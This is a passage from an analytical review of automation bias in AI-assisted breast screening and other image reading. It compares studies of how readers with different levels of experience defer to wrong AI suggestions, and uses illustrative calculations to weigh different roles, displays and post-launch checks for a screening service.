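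## Allowing for reader expertise

Whether an image is hard depends partly on who reads it, so a service also needs to know which readers an AI is likely to mislead. "Experience" can mean several things. Skill is how well a reader tells cancer from its absence without help, measured by d′. Years in the job are easier to count, but a radiologist can work for fifteen years and read few mammograms. Familiarity with an AI tool teaches a reader where it tends to fail. Confidence is how sure a reader feels, justifiably or not. Many studies group readers by years alone, so any of these could explain a difference between their groups.

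### Wrong suggestions at three levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading findings on breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

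The table shows how often each group gave the correct category. The years come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), and the months of mammography from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Readers | Average years of experience | Average months of mammography | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
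|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 | 5 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 | 13 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 | 130 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch calls it surprising that the suggestions affected even highly experienced radiologists. The very experienced group still resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others. The moderately experienced group had nearly twice as many years of experience as the inexperienced group but only eight more months of mammography, and it did hardly any better. Practice reading mammograms may therefore matter more than total years of experience, although five very experienced readers are too few to be sure. The groups also differed in confidence. The inexperienced radiologists gave the supposed AI a median of 9 out of 10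 for accuracy and their own ratings a median of 2.

The falls of 37 to 60 percentage points overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. Nobody rated these mammograms unaided. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of an unaided score. Its ten residents, who had 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience, matched an expert panel's exact category in 46.6% of readings without AI. If Dratsch's inexperienced readers would have done about as well alone, right suggestions raised their score by 33 points and wrong ones lowered it by 27. The two studies used different images and reference ratings, so these figures show only how much the missing comparison could matter.

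The run of ten correct suggestions probably led the radiologists to trust the program just before it began to give wrong suggestions for 30% of cases. A real AI would seldom change so abruptly. Someone who copied every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have scored 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, only the very experienced readers did as well, scoring about 71%, while the moderately experienced scored about 64% and the inexperienced about 62%.

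The outcome was also stricter than a recall decision. Categories 1 and 2 both mean that the reader found nothing suspicious, so a reader can choose the wrong one without recalling a healthy woman. Scoring the exact category can therefore exaggerate deference to the AI, but it can also miss it. In the simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, breast imaging residents saw incorrect AI estimates of risk. They changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly.

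Dratsch and colleagues found the significant difference in bias between the groups when the suggested category was too high. In screening, that mistake leads to commission errors. It is much less clear whether experience protects readers against omission errors, which are harder for a screening programme to recover from. The ten readers in the Nottingham study had a median of 14 years' experience, yet their sensitivity still fell by 32 points on the cancers that the AI missed.

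### Comparisons with an unaided read

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI, whereas Dratsch's experiment had no unaided readings. On scans that the AI had wrongly marked, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

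All three groups were about equally accurate on these scans before they saw the marks, so a difference in unaided skill can't easily explain why only some of them changed their ratings. The more experienced readers may have recognised the harmless vessel shapes that confuse an AI, or trusted their own judgement more. With 30 readings per group and apparently only three readers in each, one unusual reader could have produced much of the pattern.

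*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study, in which 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones read arm and hand X-rays. Each participant judged three examinations, first without AI help, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the pool.

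| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy before AI, where the AI was wrong | 59.0% | 68.6% |
| Accuracy after AI, where the AI was wrong | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy before AI, where the AI was right | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| Accuracy after AI, where the AI was right | 57.3% | 65.2% |

Students lost 9.6 points when the feedback was wrong, and qualified radiographers lost 4.3. Correct feedback helped both groups by a similar amount. Students also said more often than radiographers that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (32.7% against 19.3%).

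The accuracy figures are weaker than they look. Participants gave their first answers for single images but their last answers for whole examinations, so part of any change could come from that difference. The final figures for wrong feedback cover only 53 decisions by students and 39 by qualified staff, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Many participants looked at the X-rays on a phone. The finding that students changed their minds more often is more secure because it doesn't depend on the accuracy figures.

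### Confidence with and without AI

In their pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues examined experts' years of experience separately from their confidence. They scored each expert's reliance on the AI from 0 to 1. An expert who estimated 60% tumour cells alone and 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 40% would score 0.5, having moved halfway to the AI's estimate.

Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. At equal confidence, the most experienced group would therefore score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. Time pressure raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. Only two of the 28 experts had under five years' experience, so the study is better for comparing established pathologists with each other than with trainees. The reliance score also counts moves towards good and bad advice alike, so a lower score is not always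 safer.

Experts who reported more confidence in an unaided estimate relied on the AI slightly less, while those who reported more confidence in an aided estimate had relied on it more. Agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident. If so, a reader's confidence after seeing the AI's output is weak evidence that they checked it.

Cîrlig and colleagues found something similar in residents. Ten residents rated 223 breasts unaided, then four weeks later saw them again with their own earlier ratings and the output of a real AI. They changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%), moving towards the expert panel's category in 131 and away from it in 80. They changed 27% of the ratings they had first given a confidence of 2 out of 5, and 3.6% of those they had given a 5.

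Their confidence increased far more than their accuracy did. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, but exact agreement with the panel rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. In 325 readings the residents changed only their confidence, and in 83% of these they gave trust in the AI as the reason. Some of these changes could have come from taking a second look, because no residents took one without the AI for comparison. Seeing their earlier answers probably discouraged the residents from changing them, which may help explain why the AI swayed them so much less than the suggestions swayed Dratsch's readers.

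### Baggage experts who agreed with the aid more often

Evidence from baggage screening seems to contradict the idea that experts defer less. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) compared certified screeners with students. Both groups looked for guns and knives, and half of the participants had an aid. The aid improved the students' detection but not the screeners', yet the screeners agreed with it more often. They reported a target on 76% of the images it flagged, compared with 58% for students, and agreed with it on 96% of unflagged images, compared with 88% for students.

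Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners judged the aid's reliability better than students did and used it to confirm their own decisions. A simpler explanation is that compliance measures agreement, and skilled people agree more with an aid that is usually right, even if they ignore it. The screeners' average d′ was 2.31 and the students' was 1.32. If three quarters of the flags were right, these figures and each group's decision criterion imply that screeners who ignored the aid would have reported targets on about 62% of flagged images, and students on about 46%. This 16-point gap is nearly as large as the observed gap of 18 points. Both groups agreed with the flags somewhat more often than this estimate predicts, by similar amounts.

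The calculation is rough because it uses averages that include people without the aid. The compliance figures also leave out three screeners who chose to work without support and may have trusted the aid least. Because the aid never missed a gun or knife, the experiment couldn't show whether experts make fewer omission errors.

### Experience as a predictor of who gains

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who see chest X-rays regularly but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with advice, which was wrong in two. Of the radiologists, 27.5% misdiagnosed both of those cases and 28.3% got both right, compared with 41.7% and 17.3% of the other physicians.

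Gaube and colleagues describe physicians who misread both cases with wrong advice as susceptible, but two cases are too few to identify a lasting trait. If every radiologist had had the group's average chance of being right, about 50% on each case, a quarter would have got both wrong and a quarter both right by luck, which is close to what happened. The group averages are more informative. With wrong advice, radiologists were right about 50% of the time and the other physicians about 38%. With right advice, accuracy was higher by nearly the same amount in both groups, 40 points for radiologists and 38 for the other physicians.

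The radiologists also rated advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they followed it just as much. An expert's stated scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence that they judge images independently of it. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would follow wrong advice.

The largest study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), instead examined who benefits on balance. It analysed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays with and without AI. Across all findings, the AI's effect on a radiologist's estimates ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better on a 100-point scale. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who gained, either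 separately or together.

Radiologists' unaided skill did not reliably predict how much they gained from AI. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both unaided error and the gain from AI, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more, but the link was no longer significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases can create such a link because a radiologist who makes an unlucky mistake on one reading will usually do better on the next reading of that case, even if the AI contributes nothing. More skilled radiologists still outperformed less skilled ones when both used AI.

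The AI's own error did predict the effect. Radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, and got worse by 16.8 when it was more than 80 points off. Only 371 estimates involved errors that large, compared with more than 176,000 in the most accurate band, so a radiologist's average gain depended almost entirely on the response to good advice. Yu and colleagues therefore do not contradict Dratsch's finding that experienced readers resist bad advice better.

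### More to lose and less to gain

The studies disagree largely because they measured different things. Experts are right more often before they see the advice, so wrong advice can turn more of their correct answers into errors. They also have fewer mistakes for good advice to correct, and they may discount good advice along with bad. The table gives an invented example, which assumes that each reader is as accurate on images the AI gets wrong as on the rest.

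| | Less skilled reader | More skilled reader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right without AI | 50% | 80% |
| Right opinions dropped after wrong advice | 40% | 25% |
| Wrong opinions corrected after right advice | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy lost when the advice is wrong | 20 points | 20 points |
| Accuracy gained when the advice is right | 30 points | 8 points |
| Net change if the AI is right 90% of the time | +25 points | +5 points |
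| Net change if the AI is right 70% of the time | +15 points | about 0 |

The skilled reader is much less likely to abandon a right opinion, yet wrong advice lowers both readers' accuracy by 20 points. This could explain why the accuracy gap between right and wrong advice was almost the same for Gaube's two groups. The last row shows how a study with many planted errors could make AI look useless to experts, even though a more accurate AI would help them a little.

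The aneurysm and radiography studies, which recorded unaided answers, found that wrong output swayed more experienced readers less. The pathology scores suggest that experience reduces reliance on advice in general. But Rainey's qualified radiographers gained slightly more from correct feedback than the students did, so experts don't always discount good advice. Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists, which fits the larger gain expected for less skilled readers. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* also fits this expectation.

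Experts may also resist bad advice because they can check it faster. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained screeners searched bags more quickly than novices. In a busy session, a reader has time to check a mark if it takes five seconds, but may not if it takes twenty. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments above tested it.

### Where expertise can act under each role

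When the AI only advises, a reader's expertise can affect the result for every image. It helps the reader keep correct flags, dismiss false ones and find cancers that the AI missed. Expertise can help in fewer places as the AI gains authority. Suppose an AI flags 85% of cancers. An experienced reader recalls 95% of the flagged cancers and 40% of the unflagged ones, and an inexperienced reader recalls 90% and 20%. These values are invented, and the sensitivities come from the formulas for each rule.

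| Rule | Experienced reader | Inexperienced reader | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI advises | 86.8% | 79.5% | 7.3 points |
| Every flag forces recall | 91.0% | 88.0% | 3.0 points |
| Unflagged images hidden | 80.8% | 76.5% | 4.3 points |
| AI alone | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |

Forced recall helps inexperienced readers more, by 8.5 points compared with 4.3 for experienced readers, because inexperienced readers would otherwise dismiss more correct flags. A service with many new readers therefore has a stronger case for requiring some further check on flagged images. It also has a stronger case for hiding unflagged images, since new readers would find fewer of the cancers among them. But inexperienced readers may also dismiss fewer false flags, and forced recall would send every woman with a false flag to the clinic regardless of who was reading.

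When the AI decides, people apply their expertise later, in arbitration if the decision rule includes it and at the assessment clinic. Arbitrators never see the cases that the AI and the first reader both clear, so a service that replaces second readers with AI may need its more experienced readers for first reads as well as for arbitration.

Only part of this argument has experimental support. The Dratsch and aneurysm studies tested readers with different levels of experience who received AI advice, mainly advice that overstated the suspicion of disease. Warren and colleagues studied arbitration but did not compare junior and senior arbitrators. None of the studies described here varied both the reader's expertise and the AI's authority. An experiment could do so by recording trainees' and specialists' unaided decisions on a set of mammograms, then giving them the same mammograms with AI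 advice and in arbitration.

The differences between readers found in experiments may also be larger than those in a screening service. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists had five months of mammography experience, whereas an established NHS reader reports at least 4,000 screening cases a year. Testing how each established reader responds to the AI will probably distinguish between them better than counting their years of service. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring that response on cases that resemble the service's patients.

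### Learning to read with AI

Today's experienced readers learned to read images without modern AI. A trainee who always sees the AI's marks may take longer to learn what an unmarked cancer looks like, or may never learn it well. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* raises this concern about ultrasound trainees, because they need unaided skill to recognise when the AI is wrong. The review acknowledges that nobody has directly shown such a loss of skill in sonographers.

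The closest clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy and concerns skill that people already had. Sánchez cites a study of clinics that had begun to use AI routinely. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before the clinics adopted AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or working conditions could explain some of the fall. It also can't show what happens to people who never practised without AI, who might be worse off because they have no earlier skill to recover.

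AI can also teach readers. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 residents who learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The study is very small, and training with software is different from seeing its answer for every patient. Trainees who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's get feedback on their own judgement, while those who see the AI's answer first may learn mainly to agree with it.

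*Radiology AI training and assessment* lists as one of the field's unanswered questions whether residents should have AI tools from the start of their training. A trial could answer this by randomly assigning residents to start with or without AI, then eventually giving both groups the same test without it, on images that include cancers the AI had missed. Measuring only their accuracy with AI would not be enough, because the residents in Cîrlig's study became more confident with it while their exact agreement with experts barely changed.

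The question matters even for a service that plans to let the AI decide most cases. Its future arbitrators will still have to judge the images on which a colleague and the AI disagree, but they will have read fewer mammograms on their own than today's arbitrators.

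## Choosing a role, a display and checks in service

A service that knows what its AI flags and how its readers respond can compare roles for the AI by calculation before choosing one. The example below applies three of the rules described earlier to 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer: advice to a single radiologist, independent reading with arbitration, and removal of unflagged images.

| Assumption | Women with cancer | Women without cancer |
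|---|---:|---:|
| AI flags the image | 85% (a) | 5% (a₀) |
| Advised reader recalls a flagged woman | 90% (c) | 20% (c₀) |
| Advised reader recalls an unflagged woman | 30% (m) | 1.0% (m₀) |
| Reader without advice recalls a woman the AI flagged | 70% | 10% |
| Reader without advice recalls a woman the AI did not flag | 40% | 1.8% |
| Arbitrators recall after a disagreement | 60% | 25% |

These values are invented, but they resemble earlier results. The reader without advice has a sensitivity of 65.5% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, similar to the Danish first readers, and the advised reader's sensitivity of 81% is close to MASAI's. The arbitrators' 60% is a guess. In London, arbitrators upheld only a quarter of the flags that the AI alone had raised on cancers diagnosed later, but over nine tenths of the recalls for cancers that doctors had found at the time.

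The formulas for each rule then give these totals.

| Rule | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled | All women recalled | First reads by radiologists | Arbitrations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Advice | 114 | 1,938 | 2,424 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Independent reading | 130 | 2,040 | 2,510 | 100,000 | 6,362 |
| Removal of unflagged images | 141 | 994 | 1,453 | 5,480 | 0 |

At the Danish rates, ordinary double reading without AI would miss about 156 cancers and recall about 2,080 healthy women, with 200,000 reads.

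Advice does better than independent reading here on every measure, but choosing between advice and removal requires a value judgement. By reading the unflagged images, the service finds 27 more cancers and recalls 944 more healthy women, or 35 for each extra cancer found. It also pays for about 3,500 reads per extra cancer. Someone has to decide whether the extra cancers found justify the added recalls and reads, preferably before seeing which product that decision favours.

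The benefit of finding an additional cancer also varies. Conti and colleagues report that in MASAI's first safety analysis, the AI group had 244 cancers and the control group 203. Cancers in situ accounted for 22 of the 41 extra cancers. These have not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began, and some would never have harmed the woman.

### What changes the choice

If the service accepts up to 40 false recalls to find one more cancer and ignores the cost of reading, having the AI advise is narrowly the best rule. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each cell gives the number of cancers missed, then the number of healthy women recalled.

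| Change | Advice | Independent reading | Removal | Best rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | 114 / 1,938 | 130 / 2,040 | 141 / 994 | Advice |
| m falls from 30% to 20% | 123 / 1,938 | 130 / 2,040 | 141 / 994 | Removal |
| c falls from 90% to 85% | 140 / 1,938 | 130 / 2,040 | 167 / 994 | Independent |
| a rises from 85% to 95% | 78 / 1,938 | 91 / 2,040 | 87 / 994 | Removal |
| a₀ rises from 5% to 10% | 114 / 2,883 | 130 / 3,633 | 141 / 1,988 | Advice |
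| c₀ rises from 20% to 40% | 114 / 2,932 | 130 / 2,040 | 141 / 1,988 | Independent |
| m₀ rises from 1.0% to 1.5% | 114 / 2,410 | 130 / 2,040 | 141 / 994 | Removal |
| Arbitrators keep 75% of disputed cancers, not 60% | 114 / 1,938 | 101 / 2,040 | 141 / 994 | Independent |

Most of these changes are small enough that a service could mistake one value for the other. Advice does worse than removal once m drops below about 26%, and worse than independent reading once c drops below about 86%. Doubling the AI's false flags makes every rule worse but doesn't change their ranking.

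The row for m applies if readers find fewer of the unflagged cancers but raise as many false alarms, as they might if they stopped searching properly. If they only became stricter about recalling patients, m₀ would fall too. With m at 20% and m₀ at 0.6%, reading the unflagged images leads to about 31 false recalls per cancer found, and advice remains the best rule. The service therefore needs to measure both m and m₀.

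Removal looks drastic in this example because the same cut-off is used to flag images and to remove them. A service can set a much lower cut-off for removal. Suppose the lower cut-off clears 70% of healthy women and 3% of women with cancer, and readers get the AI's advice on everyone else. The service would save about 69,600 reads and miss five or six cancers that advised readers would have found. That is roughly one missed cancer for every 12,900 reads saved, a much better ratio than removing every unflagged image would give.

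The AI's certainty may improve the selection further. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study in which Verboom and colleagues applied a rule based on the AI's confidence to more than 40,000 past examinations. Radiologists' workload fell by 38%, and the recall and detection rates did not change. According to the medical outlet AJMC, the researchers concluded that an optimised version could let the AI decide alone only when the probability of cancer is low and the AI's certainty is high. The study was retrospective, so it can't show how radiologists would read a list of only the harder examinations.

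### The threshold

Taib and colleagues concluded from the Nottingham experiment that services should consider the AI's misses when setting thresholds, because those misses harmed readers' performance most. A lower threshold reduces AI misses but produces more marks.

When Elhakim and colleagues lowered the AI's cut-off from 9.71 to 9.57 in the Danish data, the AI caught another 5% of the cancers and flagged another 1.3% of the healthy women. The same change in the example would flag about 31 more cancers and 1,290 more healthy women. At the assumed rates, readers would then recall 18 more women with cancer and 245 more without, or about 13 false recalls per additional cancer, which most services would accept.

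Lowering the threshold adds little reading time. In Nottingham, images with four or more marks took nine seconds longer to read than unmarked ones. Even if every newly flagged image took that much longer, the total would be just over three hours per 100,000 women. The greater danger is that the extra false marks make readers more likely to dismiss marks. If c fell from 90% to 86.6%, the whole gain would disappear, so a service should check c again after lowering its threshold.

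### First opinions and second opinions

Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, calls reading before opening the AI's output the easiest protection against anchoring. An experiment Pesapane led gives this advice surprisingly little support. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, May 2026), six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one.

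AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when radiologists saw the AI's category first, they followed a wrong one in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own opinion first, they abandoned a correct one for the AI's wrong category in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The first figure can include readings they would have got wrong anyway, whereas the second counts only changes of mind. Committing to an opinion first may therefore have protected these readers even less than the two percentages suggest.

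A service still has good reasons to collect first opinions. They make the reader search the whole image before any mark appears, and they are the only routine record for measuring deference directly. If recording an opinion takes five seconds, doing it for every image would add about 140 hours per 100,000 women. Doing it in a random tenth of sessions would add about 14 hours and might provide enough data.

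Telling readers whether an opinion came from a colleague or an AI takes almost no effort, and it increased corrections in the Strasbourg experiment. Showing them a second opinion alongside the AI's has a clearer drawback. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had online workers use an AI's recommendation to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. When the workers always saw a second opinion, they followed fewer of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct advice. They took longer, grew more confident in their correct decisions, and were no more accurate overall. The effect was similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

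In a further experiment, workers could choose to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked followed fewer AI mistakes without rejecting more good advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. The experiment used film reviews, which are very different from mammograms, and people who ask for help may differ from those who don't. Still, the result suggests letting a reader call in a colleague on a doubtful case instead of showing two opinions on every case.

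### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. In the Milan study, radiologists followed the AI's wrong categories less often when they had a heatmap. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% with the AI first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% with the AI second. The two least experienced readers improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% with the AI first.

In the experiment, fewer errors occurred when heatmaps were shown. The claim in AuntMinnieEurope's headline that AI can make an error "more persuasive" comes from a remark by Pesapane about confident algorithms in general, not from a finding about heatmaps. In a separate column on teaching residents, Pesapane does warn that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing, but the study's main results don't demonstrate that effect.

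They don't rule it out either. When a real AI mistakes overlapping tissue for a tumour, its heatmap will probably highlight the same tissue and so support the mistake. In Milan, the researchers changed the category by hand. If the heatmap still came from the AI's original assessment, as AuntMinnieEurope's description implies, it may have contradicted the false category and revealed the planted error.

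The order of the sessions is another problem. The radiologists read the mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, at least a month apart. By the last session they had judged each case twice and used an AI that was often wrong, so they might have grown more sceptical even without heatmaps. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. With the AI first, the raw counts imply that heatmaps cut the odds of following a wrong category to 0.38 times their previous level, but the study's adjusted figure is 0.56. The adjusted figure would mean a fall from 36% to about 24%, not 18%.

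In an experiment that RSNA described in 2024, Yi, Huang and colleagues gave physicians AI advice with either local explanations, which pointed to the relevant part of the image, or global ones, which explained the AI's reasoning more generally. When the advice was correct, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Physicians accepted the AI's diagnosis faster with local explanations, whether or not it was right. The experiment had no group without explanations, but it gives no sign that pointing to a place on the image helps people catch the AI's mistakes.

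Many heatmaps also point to the wrong place. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of such explanations, none of which tested their effect on readers. In one benchmark, the hottest point of maps made with Grad-CAM, the method used in Milan, fell inside the box a radiologist had drawn around the lesion 41% of the time, and no more often when the AI had correctly detected a cancer. For two related methods, the figures were 30% and 35%. Maps designed for the task did better in another study, at up to 64%.

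A misplaced heatmap can lead readers to reject a correct AI recommendation to recall a patient. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* describes a case from its 2026 reader study. The AI correctly classified a lesion as malignant, but seven of the eight readers thought its heatmap highlighted the wrong region. Seven readers kept their original diagnosis of benign, and one, a senior reader, changed to malignant. This is a single case, chosen as an example of failure, but such cases would not be rare with heatmaps that miss more than half of the lesions.

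This evidence supports trying heatmaps, but not yet relying on them as a safeguard. A service could ask the vendor how often the heatmap's hottest point falls on the cancer, then test its own readers on the AI's real mistakes. Half the readers would see the heatmaps first and half would see them last.

### Showing uncertainty

An AI can also show readers how far to trust each output. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented at the 2026 RSNA conference. The system sorts mammograms into three zones, for reliable positive, reliable negative and uncertain results. For mammograms in the uncertain zone, it advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

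Mean sensitivity was 95% with this display, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. (The summary above Hall's article gives 93% instead of 95%.) Negative predictive value, the share of "no recall" results that are correct, was 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4% respectively.

The negative predictive values show that cancer was far more common in the test than in screening. In a population with six cancers per 1,000, a reader who recalled nobody would have a negative predictive value of 99.4%. A value of 66.4% is possible only if a large share of the women in the test had cancer, probably around half. The differences in negative predictive value would almost disappear in a screening service.

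The gain in sensitivity is more interesting, but specificity and the area under the curve did not differ significantly between the conditions. The display may have made readers more willing to recall patients without making them much better at recognising cancer, or the study may have been too small to detect an improvement. Bahl called for larger reader studies and for tests in varied screening populations. Until these are done, the result supports running a local trial more than making a purchase.

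A simpler display would show a probability, which Dratsch suggested to RSNA as one way to reduce automation bias. The AI's score can't be used as that probability because, as Pesapane points out, a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. In the worked example, 510 of the 5,480 flagged women have cancer, about one in 11, compared with one in 1,050 of the unflagged women. Readers who see "one in 11" know that most flags are false but that dismissing them all would be reckless. The service would have to recalculate the figures whenever the threshold, the software or the population changed.

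Even well-calibrated probabilities won't identify the individual cancers that the AI misses with high confidence. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident and that nobody can detect this from the output alone.

### Training on known failures

Several of the researchers recommend training readers on the mistakes an AI commonly makes, but few have tested the effect of this training separately. Sossavi and colleagues gave all their second readers a one-page summary of the AI's failures, so nobody knows how much it helped. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training in how AI behaves reduced inappropriate reliance, but only among people with certain characteristics. They also report that exercises that made people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

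A teaching set should therefore include the AI's correct calls as well as its mistakes, especially faint cancers that it marked and readers dismissed. Otherwise readers may learn only to trust it less. The best cases come from the readers' own patients. Pesapane advises radiologists to write a one-line note whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them, because after a year the notes will show where the tool fails on those patients.

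Training should also cover management decisions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents followed a wrong AI estimate when choosing management in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, and practice in naming findings would not have corrected those errors. They chose a wrong category with the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

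### Checks after launch

Overall agreement rates are easy to collect but nearly useless for detecting omission errors. In the worked example, if m fell from 30% to 20%, advised readers would miss nine more cancers, yet their reliance would rise from 98.97% to 98.98%. Compliance is only slightly more informative. If readers accepted 80% of true flags instead of 90%, they would miss 51 more cancers, but compliance would fall only from 26.5% to 25.6%.

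A service can learn more from compliance rates by breaking them down by reader, AI score, breast density and type of finding. A reader who dismisses most high-scoring masses could still have an ordinary compliance rate overall. But the service also needs cases where it knows whether cancer was present.

Airports get those by projecting fake threats onto real bags. A screening service could add old mammograms with known diagnoses to its ordinary lists. A reader with 4,000 cases a year would normally see about four cancers that the AI had not flagged. If the service added 40 more such cancers, it could estimate that reader's m to within about 14 percentage points. For 20 readers together, the margin would be about three points, or somewhat wider because they would share cases.

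Inserting cases has drawbacks. Forty extra cancers would raise the share of cancers on the reader's list from 0.6% to 1.6%, which might itself make the reader more willing to recall women. The list also needs inserted healthy women and flagged cancers, so that readers can't infer the answer from an image being unfamiliar. Inserted cases need earlier mammograms for comparison where readers would usually have them, and the computer system must block any result letters for these cases. A separate test session would avoid these complications, but readers would know that it was a test.

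The service should review overruled AI flags soon after the read, while a review can still help the woman. In the example, readers overrule the flags of 4,027 women, of whom 51, or one in 79, have cancer. A second look at all of them would take about 34 hours at 30 seconds each, the time GEMINI reviewers needed for most cases. The reviewers would not recognise every cancer, as the London study showed, so the service should also follow the women they clear.

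Interval cancers provide the most important check but also the slowest, because some take years to appear. For each one, the service should look up whether the AI flagged the image and what the reader first thought and finally decided. It should then mix the images with normal ones and give them to readers who can't see the AI's output. If those readers often recall patients whose cancers the AI didn't flag, the original readers' deference to the AI may have caused some of the misses.

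Automation bias will be hard to detect in a small number of cases. In the example, advised readers miss 114 cancers, including 51 that they dismiss despite an AI flag. The AI did not flag the other 63, but readers without advice would have recalled only nine of those, so blaming all 63 on automation bias would greatly overstate its effect.

Several records together can show which way behaviour is moving.

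| Sign | Likely meaning | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Readers miss more inserted cancers without a flag, but no more with one | Growing deference | Compare their first and final opinions |
| Readers miss more of both | A stricter criterion | See whether false recalls have fallen too |
| Reads of unflagged images get shorter | Less thorough search, or more practice | Insert more unflagged cancers |
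| More of the overruled flags turn out to be cancer | Readers are ignoring true flags | Count the false flags each reader sees |
| The AI's flag rate changes | Drift in the software, machines or population | Run the AI again on a fixed set of old images |

The flag rate can reveal a problem within weeks. In a week with 2,000 examinations, the AI in the example should flag about 110, and chance alone would seldom change that number by more than 20. Sensitivity takes far longer to check, and the harm from a delay depends on the AI's role. If drift lowered the AI's sensitivity from 85% to 80%, the service would miss 18 more cancers per 100,000 women if the AI advises and 27 more if it removes images. A service that removes images therefore also needs the blind re-reading of a random sample described earlier.

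Somebody has to be responsible for these checks and have the authority to act on them. It helps to write down in advance which results would lead the service to change the threshold, withdraw the AI's marks or return to double reading.

### What the law asks

The EU AI Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and, as Gitau notes, requires human oversight, traceability and monitoring after the product reaches the market. Article 14 requires providers to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

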